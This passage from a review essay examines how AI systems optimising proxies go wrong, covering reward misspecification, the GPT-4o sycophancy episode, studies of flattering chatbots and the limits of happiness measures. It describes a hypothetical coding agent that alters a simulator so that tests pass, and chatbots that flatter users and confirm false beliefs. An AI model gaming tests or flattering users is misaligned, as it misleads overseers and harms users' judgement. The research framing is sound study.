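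A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding too many things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that give some reward for things that are useful only as a step towards something else. Suppose the care home can arrange a family party on one day in a hundred, that each party is worth 1 point, and that preparing for parties is worth nothing in itself. If the designers give the system 0.02 points for each day it spends preparing, it can earn more by preparing forever than the roughly 0.01 points a day it would get from holding parties. The less often parties are possible, the smaller the mistaken reward needed to make the system keep preparing and never hold one.

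### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

Falling short of the present can mean anything from a nuisance to a disaster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, grade the possibilities using two reference values. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the machine. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. (Formally, they take the simplest such course of events, meaning the one with the shortest description as a computer program.) For any η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if

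value achieved ≤ (1 − η) × baseline value + η × orthogonal value

A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. In a small grid world that Marklund and colleagues solve exactly, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good state people have already brought about and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. The orthogonal value is 0, so a machine that achieved only 3.9 would have undone half the benefit.

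They chose the orthogonal value over the worst possible one because people usually worry about indifferent machines rather than malicious ones. In the building game Minecraft, for example, the baseline might be a city that a player has worked on for years and will continue to improve. Replacing it with randomly chosen blocks, or with empty air, would be a catastrophe. A city of giant spider-shaped buildings would be even worse for a player with a phobia of spiders, but a machine is unlikely to build one by accident.

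In earlier work, the same three researchers asked how much information about people's wishes an objective must contain for a highly capable machine to pursue it safely. They used a similar pair of reference values. Contemporary value is the most a machine can expect to achieve when it knows neither how this particular world works nor what these particular people want. Primordial value is what a highly capable machine achieves when its objective contains no information about what people want.

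The researchers expect the primordial value to be much lower. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, and a clumsy machine changes little of it, while a capable machine with an unrelated objective rearranges it. In one of their examples, a coding agent works on software for preventing power cuts. An agent that acts at random will hardly ever get a change accepted. But a skilled agent whose objective is to reduce the number of outages while passing simulated tests might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, which risks a catastrophic blackout.

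They set a safety threshold somewhere between the two values and proved that staying above it requires a minimum amount of information. The main version of the proof relies on these conditions:

- The designers fix the objective before the machine learns about its environment, and the objective judges only outcomes.
- The machine knows how its actions lead to outcomes and chooses whatever scores highest.
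- Which outcomes are attainable has no connection with which ones people want.
- The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other.

The minimum is the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, divided by p, the chance that a capable machine could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried.

A simplified case shows why they multiply. Suppose that 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe and only 1 in a million is attainable, and that the designers can't tell in advance which ones will be attainable. Sort the outcomes at random into a million piles, of which a single pile will turn out to be attainable. The machine will bring about whichever outcome in that pile the objective ranks highest. The designers therefore need an objective that ranks a safe outcome highest in nearly every pile, like a contingency plan with a million entries. If they want the result to be safe 90%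 of the time, the information they need for each pile is at least

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.001) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.999) ≈ 8.5 bits

where one bit is the most that anyone can learn from a yes-or-no answer. For a million piles, that makes 8.5 million bits.

This is only about one megabyte, the size of a photograph. The three researchers arrive at an impractical amount because they assume much larger figures. For the coding agent, an outcome is an entire future history of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of entries.

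Such figures are plausible only if judging one outcome hardly helps with judging the others, and people don't learn values that way. Someone who knows that it is bad to sedate residents on a Tuesday knows that it is also bad on a Wednesday. The researchers extend their proof to outcomes grouped into categories, with the same value throughout each category. They argue that this grouping needn't reduce the number of entries, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This seems doubtful for broad categories. "The residents have a good lunch and nobody drugs them" covers an enormous number of possible afternoons, and a capable machine could almost always bring about at least one of them. With p close to 1, the contingency plan shrinks to a single entry. The difficulty is then defining the category so that everything in it is good, which the researchers assume has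 already been done.

It is also doubtful that what people want is unrelated to what is attainable. Marklund and colleagues themselves point out in their paper on catastrophe that people need oxygen because they evolved on a planet that has it. Some of what people want most is easy to provide for the same reason.

Still, the calculation gives a rough idea of how little information human ratings contain. A person who picks the better of two answers provides at most one bit, so specifying even the one-megabyte objective would take at least 8.5 million choices. But developers don't rely on ratings alone, because a reward model is usually built from a language model that already contains knowledge of what people want.

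### Goldilocks' Law

The same researchers also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. A machine capable enough to do harm with a proxy may do good with it if something limits how hard it optimises.

To model the limit, they start with an even mixture of all the behaviours that look best before anyone knows the details of the world. The machine may move away from this mixture to raise its proxy score, but it pays a penalty for the distance, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the last section. It maximises

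λ × expected proxy score − KL divergence from the starting mixture

where λ is the optimisation pressure. The solution is to multiply each behaviour's starting probability by e^(λ × score) and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With λ at zero nothing changes, and as λ grows, the behaviour with the highest score takes over.

Suppose the care home's system can choose from 1,000 daily routines that all look equally good at first. Of these, 900 make no difference, so their score and true value are both 0. Another 99 involve better food and music, and their score and true value are both 1. The last one sedates everybody, and its score is 2 but its true value is −10.

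| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of sedation | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 12% | −0.62 |
| 5 | 59% | −5.5 |

At first, pressure helps because there are far more good routines than terrible ones. Later it does harm because the terrible one has the highest score. (A 1.5% chance of sedating everybody would be unacceptable in a real care home, whatever the average.)

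The theorem shows that, however few bits of information the designers can supply, some proxy within that limit beats the contemporary value at some amount of pressure. It requires only that some of the behaviours that look equally good at the outset may really be better than others. If the number of bits is too small for safety at full strength, the same proxy that helps at low pressure leads to catastrophe at high pressure. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every proxy has a useful range, and it gives no way to find the right pressure without knowing the true values.

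### Do present systems meet the conditions?

The results of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Neth guarantee harm only at the limit of optimisation. As Neth acknowledges, they don't show how soon things get worse. In his example, a machine that stopped at 94% of the highest possible happiness would have done no harm. Developers also stop training long before any limit. But harm can begin earlier, since the overoptimisation curves in the last section turned down after an amount of optimisation that a laboratory could easily reach.

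The assumption of a single fixed proxy is only partly true of today's chatbots. As Maier and colleagues describe, developers train general-purpose models in several stages, each with a different objective and a penalty for moving too far from the result of the previous stage. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, harm is no longer guaranteed once people can replace the proxy or switch the machine off at regular intervals. But replacing the proxy doesn't help if every proxy leaves out the same thing. For example, a developer might go from ratings of single answers to ratings of whole conversations without measuring how users are doing a year later.

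Present systems fit the idea of a full maximiser least well. The penalty for moving away from an earlier model is much like the one in Goldilocks' Law, and developers usually freeze a model's parameters before release, so it doesn't keep training against the proxy while people use it. Training can also get stuck. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes how a model can linger on a bad kind of answer with a mediocre proxy score, if that score is above the model's current average and the model already gives such answers more often than the best one. The model then never gets near the proxy's maximum, and people are no better off.

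A trained model could still behave like a maximiser when it carries out a task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same questions and coding tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. They divided each model's errors into bias, meaning errors repeated on every attempt, and variance, meaning errors that differ between attempts. Steady pursuit of a wrong goal would appear as bias. Variance made up a larger share of the errors the longer the models spent reasoning or acting. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected. Among models of the same family, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the trend was noisy and, if anything, went the other way.

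This is good evidence that those models were not relentless maximisers, but they date from 2025, and the tasks gave them little opportunity to pursue a proxy at the expense of anything else. Inconsistency in a single attempt also gives only limited protection. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts made the results more consistent. A developer who generates a thousand answers and keeps the one with the highest score is also maximising the proxy, even if the model is not.

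The proof about ignored features also assumes that they compete with the counted ones for resources, but sometimes they don't. A resident who is ill or in pain smiles less, so a system that can raise its score only through real smiles has a reason to protect the residents' health. Lowering health would then increase the resources needed to produce happiness, and health would stay well above its minimum. This lasts only until the system finds a source of smiles that takes fewer resources and doesn't depend on health, such as a sedative or the footage of laughing strangers.

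Competition is a fair description of recommender systems, because each post shown takes the place of another and people have limited time. It fits a chatbot's answers less well, because a true answer need not be longer than a false one. But when the answer that would please a user differs from the one that would help her, the chatbot can't fully give both, and a score based only on her approval will be higher for the pleasing one.

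## What happened when chatbots were trained on their users' approval?

Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under its replies. The thumbs-up is a close counterpart of Hibbard's smile. A company can collect millions of thumbs-ups, and they usually go to good answers, but a reply can please a person without helping her.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to stop visiting her mother in a care home. The chatbot could tell her that she has done more than enough and deserves to put herself first, or it could ask how her mother has been since the last visit. The comforting reply will probably get more thumbs-ups. But a thumbs-up only records how the daughter feels a few seconds after reading, not how her mother is or what the daughter will think of her decision in a year.

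### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

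OpenAI trains its updates partly on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and changed how memory and fresher data were used. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

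Each of the changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 7 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. Training uses a weighted average of the two signals, and each of three changes shifts a quarter of the weight from the primary signal to the thumbs signal.

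| Weight on thumbs | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 7.75 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 7.50 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 7.25 | 8 |

The candid reply stays well ahead after any one or two of the changes, but with all three, training starts to favour flattery, even though none of the added signals is useless or perverse.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the thumbs data were one of several causes it named. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened generally. In a shorter statement published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

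Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version. The model did well on the evaluations, and the users seemed to like it. The A/B tests measured thumbs, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used the model. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs, so it could be expected to do well on those measures whether or not its advice had improved. Similarly, the imaginary tank detector passed its first test because the test photographs had the same weather as the training photographs.

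None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users liked it, a decision it later described as wrong.

OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty, even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It planned to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily when using their feedback. That should help when a user regrets bad advice a month later, but it can't help if the user never finds out the advice was bad.

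The episode is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer that uses it both to train a model and to test it. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because OpenAI did not separate the effect of that data from the effects of the other changes. The company also did not report whether any users ended up worse off.

### Which conversations users approve of

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has the same two buttons. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) compared the conversations that Claude's users approved of with the ones that might harm them. They counted a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

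A transcript rarely shows whether any of this has happened, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. In the daughter's case, the chatbot might assure her that her mother is manipulating her, when it has no way of knowing. It might judge whether she is a good daughter, or write the message that ends the visits, which she sends unchanged.

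They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. An AI model first removed those where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of those given by human judges, which is a fairly loose standard on such a short scale.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic put them at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Sharma and colleagues calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting somebody's beliefs. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared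 with less than 1% of those about software.

Distorted beliefs most often came from flattery. Typically, a user proposed a theory, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on it. Some users believed that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". People usually asked for Claude's verdict and accepted it, and the researchers found little sign of Claude pushing them towards such beliefs against their will.

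Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true of all three kinds of distortion and consistent across subjects, so it doesn't just reflect people giving higher ratings when they talk about relationships.

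Among users who appeared to have acted on what Claude told them, ratings were below average if they seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, but still above average if they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

The method partly explains why people's approval appeared to turn to regret once they saw the consequences. The researchers could usually tell that someone had acted against her values only from remarks like "it wasn't me", and a person who writes that is unlikely to press the thumbs-up. Similarly, the signs that someone had adopted a false belief included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which suggest approval. The finding about false beliefs is still worrying, because a person who doesn't know she has been misled has no reason to lower her rating, however much later she is asked.

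These ratings have other weaknesses as evidence. They come only from people who chose to give feedback, who may differ from other users and are more likely to rate conversations that stand out. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and someone in a crisis may be grateful for one that was risky in one respect but helpful in every other. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful replies.

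Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model (another name for a reward model) favours such replies. They used one that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. With AI help, they wrote 360 prompts that invite disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used the preference model to select the best answer from increasingly large sets of those answers. If the model favoured the same replies as the users who gave thumbs-ups, the share of disempowering answers among its selections should have risen as the sets grew.

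The share hardly changed. This counts against the simple prediction that optimising for a learned version of people's preferences always makes a chatbot more disempowering. But the result is not very reassuring, since a preference model trained with honesty and harmlessness in mind did not reduce the problem. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers sometimes classified two of them differently for no apparent reason. Picking the best of 32 answers is also fairly mild optimisation compared with the overoptimisation experiments, where Gao and colleagues picked from up to 60,000.

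### Experiments with flattering chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common flattery is before testing whether it changes what people do. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and used only posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by readers. On average, 11 leading AI models endorsed what the writer had done in 51% of cases.

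They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Each person was randomly assigned a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. People with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or do anything else to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot higher for quality and trustworthiness, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company that chose between the two chatbots by their ratings would have released the one that left people less willing to repair their relationships.

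The experiment compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that took the opposite side, with no neutral chatbot between them, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as agreement. Nobody knew who was at fault in the 800 conflicts, and some participants had presumably behaved well and owed no apology.

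Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, used disputes from the Reddit forum in which readers had already judged the writer to be wrong, to avoid the problem of deciding who was at fault. Flattery had larger effects in these experiments, although the participants only imagined themselves in the writer's place. Some believed the reply came from a person and others believed it came from an AI. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less, but its flattery influenced their judgement just as much.

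Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot to the comparison and followed people for longer. In their main study, they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which easy agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

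People who used the flattering chatbot consistently felt better understood than those who used the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful, and felt better straight afterwards. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social contact (5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group), even though they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers suspect that the flattering chatbot made other people seem worse by comparison. The neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, while in the flattered group the difference was only 0.13 points.

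A fifth of a point is a small difference, and social satisfaction was one of the study's exploratory measures. Two of the main measures, intellectual humility and how well people felt understood by others, showed no reliable effect. Users rated the flattering chatbot more highly for three weeks, but their emotional wellbeing was no better as a result, which is the finding that bears most directly on proxies.

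Other trials suggest the same. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users and tracked the users' preferences over 20 daily sessions. In another trial, people talked with a chatbot for 20 minutes and reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships, according to *Tailored to you* (2026), a later paper on personalised chatbots. Sharma and colleagues reviewed both trials and wrote that neither had found a discernible long-term benefit to people's wellbeing.

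### Evidence that users see through flattery

The best evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of three dollars to share with a stranger, how to invest some money, or how much tax somebody owes. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to talk to an ordinary chatbot, talk to one instructed to be more flattering, or go straight to the decision.

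Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the user was already inclined to do. Yet people leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. They should have ended up further apart if they took the chatbot's considerations at face value, and 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected that result. The ordinary chatbot also made people somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

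Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery and discount it, as a shopper discounts a sales assistant's compliments, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. This explanation fits another of their results. Among people who used AI less than once a week, and so had less idea how much flattery to discount, opposite-leaning choices moved together less.

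This result is strong partly because every participant also made some of the decisions without a chatbot, a comparison that Cheng and colleagues' experiments lacked. But with the more flattering chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the two groups were about as far apart as without a chatbot, so the extra flattery cancelled the benefit of the advice.

The decisions were also very different from a family quarrel. A chatbot that explains tax brackets gives useful information along with the compliments. When the daughter asks about her mother, it has only the daughter's side, so its answer may contain very little useful information once she discounts the flattery. Pride and resentment are also more likely to make the flattery hard to discount.

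The studies seem to disagree about whether people want flattery. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one.

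Both results make sense if people like a moderate amount of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues offered people some flattery or none, while Conlon and Schwardmann offered them some or a lot. When Conlon and Schwardmann gave the same decisions to 102 other models from 17 companies, every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance had not grown since 2024. So competition for users' approval may not increase flattery without limit, but it could still keep flattery at the level people enjoy most. The three-week study gives some reason to think that level is higher than is good for them.

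### A score that ignores approval

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores chatbots' social behaviour against a code of conduct rather than by whether users liked it. Psychologists and people who work on user safety advised on the code. It says a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect people's relationships with one another, and not prolong a conversation beyond what the user came for. So a chatbot shouldn't flatter people unprompted, claim to have a body or a daily routine, or offer itself to a lonely person as a substitute for company. Plenty of users would give a thumbs-up to replies that break these rules.

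The benchmark consists of 969 opening messages, taken or rewritten from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Three older models answered each message, and newer models are checked against every rule that at least one of the older models broke. Another AI model carries out the resulting 3,147 checks. The researchers chose messages likely to cause trouble, so the scores don't show how often a chatbot breaks the rules in ordinary use.

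Huang and colleagues had scored 22 models when they released the benchmark in May 2026, and they have since added four. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went from the worst score to the best in 19 months, with Grok-3 failing 67.3% of the checks and Grok-4.7 failing 13.8%. GPT-6-Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, although both are more capable than Grok-4.7 on general tests. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60%. Across all the models, the most common failures were not correcting users who seemed to think they were talking to a person, and standing in for human relationships. Unprompted flattery came next, with models failing 54% of the relevant checks.

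Claude Opus 4.6 failed about 31% of the checks whether it answered immediately or reasoned at length. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can fail to act on what it understands. Grok's improved score suggests that developers can change this behaviour quickly, and that they don't have to keep it just because users approve of it.

A developer could also improve its score by training on the published messages, so Huang and colleagues withheld 229 longer conversations. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra came first and second on those too, so their good scores are unlikely to reflect only familiarity with the test. But some models did worse as conversations went on. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th on the longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech more.

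A failed check means the chatbot behaved in a way that earlier research has linked to risk, but nobody followed the users to see whether they came to harm. The code also reflects value judgements that some people reject. A chatbot could pass every check by being cold and unhelpful, so a developer that trained on this score alone would replace one proxy with another.

### When approval is a good guide

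Approval is still useful. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a user is in a good position to notice when a recipe fails or a reply misses her question. Ratings can also reflect real improvements. Without knowing which model they were using, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, and GPT-5.2's advice was at least as good at bringing opposite-leaning people together.

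Wanting comfort isn't a mistake either. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a supportive wellbeing app for students. Positive mood, loneliness and sense of belonging all changed slightly more favourably among students who had the app, though the effects on loneliness and belonging were tiny, at 0.03 and 0.04 on a standardised scale. A chatbot can therefore be warm without harming people's other relationships.

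People may also have good reasons to let someone else decide. Patients defer to doctors, and an exhausted carer may be glad to have a chatbot plan the week's meals. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone isn't the same as being disempowered, and that the high ratings they found could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Huang and colleagues likewise treat their rules as defaults that an informed adult can set aside, for instance by asking for role-play.

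Whether the comforting reply harms the daughter depends on what she wanted from it. If she has thought the matter over, decided to stop visiting, and now wants some kindness, the reply gives her what she asked for and her thumbs-up is accurate. But if she is still trying to find out whether her mother minds, she gives the same thumbs-up to a reply that comforted her, perhaps without realising that it didn't answer her question.

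Asking her again in six months would catch some mistakes, but not the kind Sharma and colleagues found, where people had adopted false beliefs and still gave high ratings. A better test is whether she would still approve if she knew what the reply had left out, for example that her mother asks for her every afternoon. If she would, it is hard to say the chatbot misled her, even if other people would have chosen differently. Her approval still couldn't show that the advice was good for her mother, who has the most to lose if the visits stop and doesn't rate the conversation.

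## Is there a measure of happiness that could safely be maximised?

Thumbs-ups are a crude measure, and a developer could replace them with something closer to people's wellbeing. *Positive AI* (2023) describes a growing movement of scholars who want AI systems to optimise wellbeing metrics directly. These scholars point out that researchers already know a good deal about defining and measuring wellbeing, and that wellbeing encompasses many other concerns about AI, such as misinformation and inequality. But a metric would be safe to maximise only if it tracks wellbeing well today and a machine can't find a way to raise it without improving wellbeing.

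### Smiles and happiness

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence that particular faces express particular emotions. Psychologists associate happiness with the Duchenne smile, in which the mouth turns up, the cheeks rise and the corners of the eyes wrinkle. The review draws on an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, covering happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. On average, people made the expected face in only 19% of emotional episodes. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression averaged 0.32.

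Durán and Fernández-Dols published a newer version of their analysis in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). The expected face appeared about 13% of the time when they counted only complete expressions, and 23% when they also counted partial ones. The average correlation between an emotion and its expected face was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, with happiness in between. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably produce their expected faces.

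A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), uses the same numbers to argue that the link is substantial, at up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. Both sides can be right because they apply different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is high for social psychology, but it means that differences in feeling account for only about 9% of the variation in people's expressions. The link is also much stronger in some situations than in others. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* reports a correlation of 0.58 between positive feelings and positive expressions among tennis players who had just won a point.

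Anyone judging happiness from a smile also needs to know how often people smile when they aren't happy, and most studies don't report this. Suppose a care-home resident is happy half the time and smiles during 19% of her happy minutes. If she smiles during 5% of her other minutes, there is a 79% chance she is happy when she smiles. If she smiles during 15% of them out of politeness, the chance is only 56%.

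People also smile for reasons other than happiness. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes an experiment in which a frustrating task and a delightful one both made participants smile. Barrett and colleagues cite two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the winner's reported happiness did.

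It is easy to make people smile by requiring it. Canon's information technology subsidiary in China installed cameras at its Beijing headquarters that let employees enter the office or book a meeting room only if they smiled, according to PetaPixel's *Canon Uses AI Cameras That Only Let Smiling Workers Inside Offices* (2021). The company wrote that it hoped to bring everyone happiness and health. A spokesperson quoted in Fox Business' *Canon will only let smiling employees into its Chinese office* said that people are mostly too shy to smile, and that they keep smiling without the system once they get used to it. Even if that is true, it is evidence only about smiling. The door opens for an employee who smiles for a second, whether she is having her best day or has just had bad news.

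Smiling also does little to make people happy. The psychologist Nicholas Coles, who had reviewed the research on posed smiles, told NPR (2019) that smiling "is not going to make any important difference in your life". In the same report, NPR mentioned a link between jobs that require workers to smile at customers and heavy drinking after work.

Better recognisers could solve part of this, for example by learning to distinguish a polite smile from a delighted one. But they would need a measure of emotion to learn from, and Barrett and colleagues found none in the body or brain that reliably separates one emotion from another. Most researchers therefore compare people's faces with what those people report feeling. A recogniser trained this way can at best make a good guess at what someone would say if asked how they feel.

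### Asking people

Happiness surveys usually use one of two kinds of question. In a life-satisfaction question, people judge their life overall, for example by rating how satisfied they are with it nowadays from 0 to 10. In a momentary question, people report how they feel right now, and researchers often send it to their phones at random times of day.

People's ratings of their feelings predict what they do, and there is no comparable evidence for smile recognisers. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used about 700,000 observations of people in Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that those who gave low ratings to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave them later. A single rating predicted such decisions better than a combined set of economic and social facts about the person.

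People can remember an experience differently from how it felt at the time. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues had 32 volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When the researchers asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, which included all the pain of the shorter trial and some more but ended less painfully.

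A system that maximised the care home's weekly survey could neglect the residents until Friday and serve cake ten minutes before the questions. If it instead maximised their answers about how they feel at the moment, it could send the questions just after lunch. It could also lower the residents' expectations, since people judge their lives partly by what they think they could have had. A resident who comes to believe that nobody her age gets visitors may report more satisfaction with a life in which she gets none. The economist Amartya Sen similarly objected to judging very poor people's lives by how contented they are, because people in lasting hardship often learn to want little.

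Even if people answer honestly, the designers must choose which kind of happiness to measure. Kahneman had argued for years that researchers should measure happiness moment by moment and add up the results. By 2018 he had come to think that people care much more about being satisfied with the story they tell about their lives. The cake on Friday is a trick if the goal is a happy week, but less obviously so if the goal is a week people will be glad to remember.

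### Frey's warning

Bruno Frey, one of the first economists to study happiness, opposes making a national happiness index the target of policy. In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007), he and Alois Stutzer argue that people have little reason to lie in a happiness survey as long as nothing depends on the result. Once governments act on the index, respondents can gain by misreporting how they feel, and governments by manipulating the figures.

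Respondents and governments may have opposite incentives to distort a happiness score. Pensioners who want a better bus service might say they are miserable, while a government facing an election would want a high score. It could reword the questions, survey people in June instead of January, or leave out groups who tend to give low answers. The errors wouldn't necessarily cancel out, and nobody could tell from the published number which side had distorted it more.

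Frey and Stutzer's evidence came mostly from official statistics on things other than happiness. Governments have redefined unemployment so that fewer people count as unemployed, and have used creative accounting to make budget deficits look smaller. These cases show that governments manipulate important numbers, but survey answers about feelings might be harder to control.

Final-year students at British universities rate their courses in the National Student Survey, and newspapers use the results in league tables. In 2008 a recording emerged of staff at Kingston University in London urging psychology students to give high ratings, because a poor ranking would make their degrees look worse to employers. The students, like their lecturers, stood to gain from a high score, and they lost nothing by exaggerating.

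Researchers who evaluate aid programmes face a subtler version of the problem. A commenter on *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people may report higher wellbeing after receiving help because they think the researcher wants to hear it, or because they hope a good report will bring more help. Either motive would make a useless programme look effective. The commenter adds that there is almost no research on how much the hope of more help affects people's answers.

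Frey's warning has had no direct test on a national scale, because little depends on the happiness figures that governments publish. But it is plausible, and it applies more strongly to a chatbot trained to raise its users' survey answers. The chatbot would have the same incentive as the lecturers, and could talk to every respondent every day for months before the survey. It could raise their answers without asking anyone to lie, by repeatedly bringing up the good parts of a user's life and changing the subject when she mentioned the rest.

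### The experience machine

Suppose engineers solved all these problems and built a meter that measured people's feelings directly and whose readings could not be faked. A machine that maximised the reading would make people feel as happy as possible. This raises the much older question of whether feeling that way would be good for them.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A user could choose her experiences for the next two years. She would then float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that she was really writing a great novel or making a friend. Others could plug in too, so nobody would need her to stay outside and look after them.

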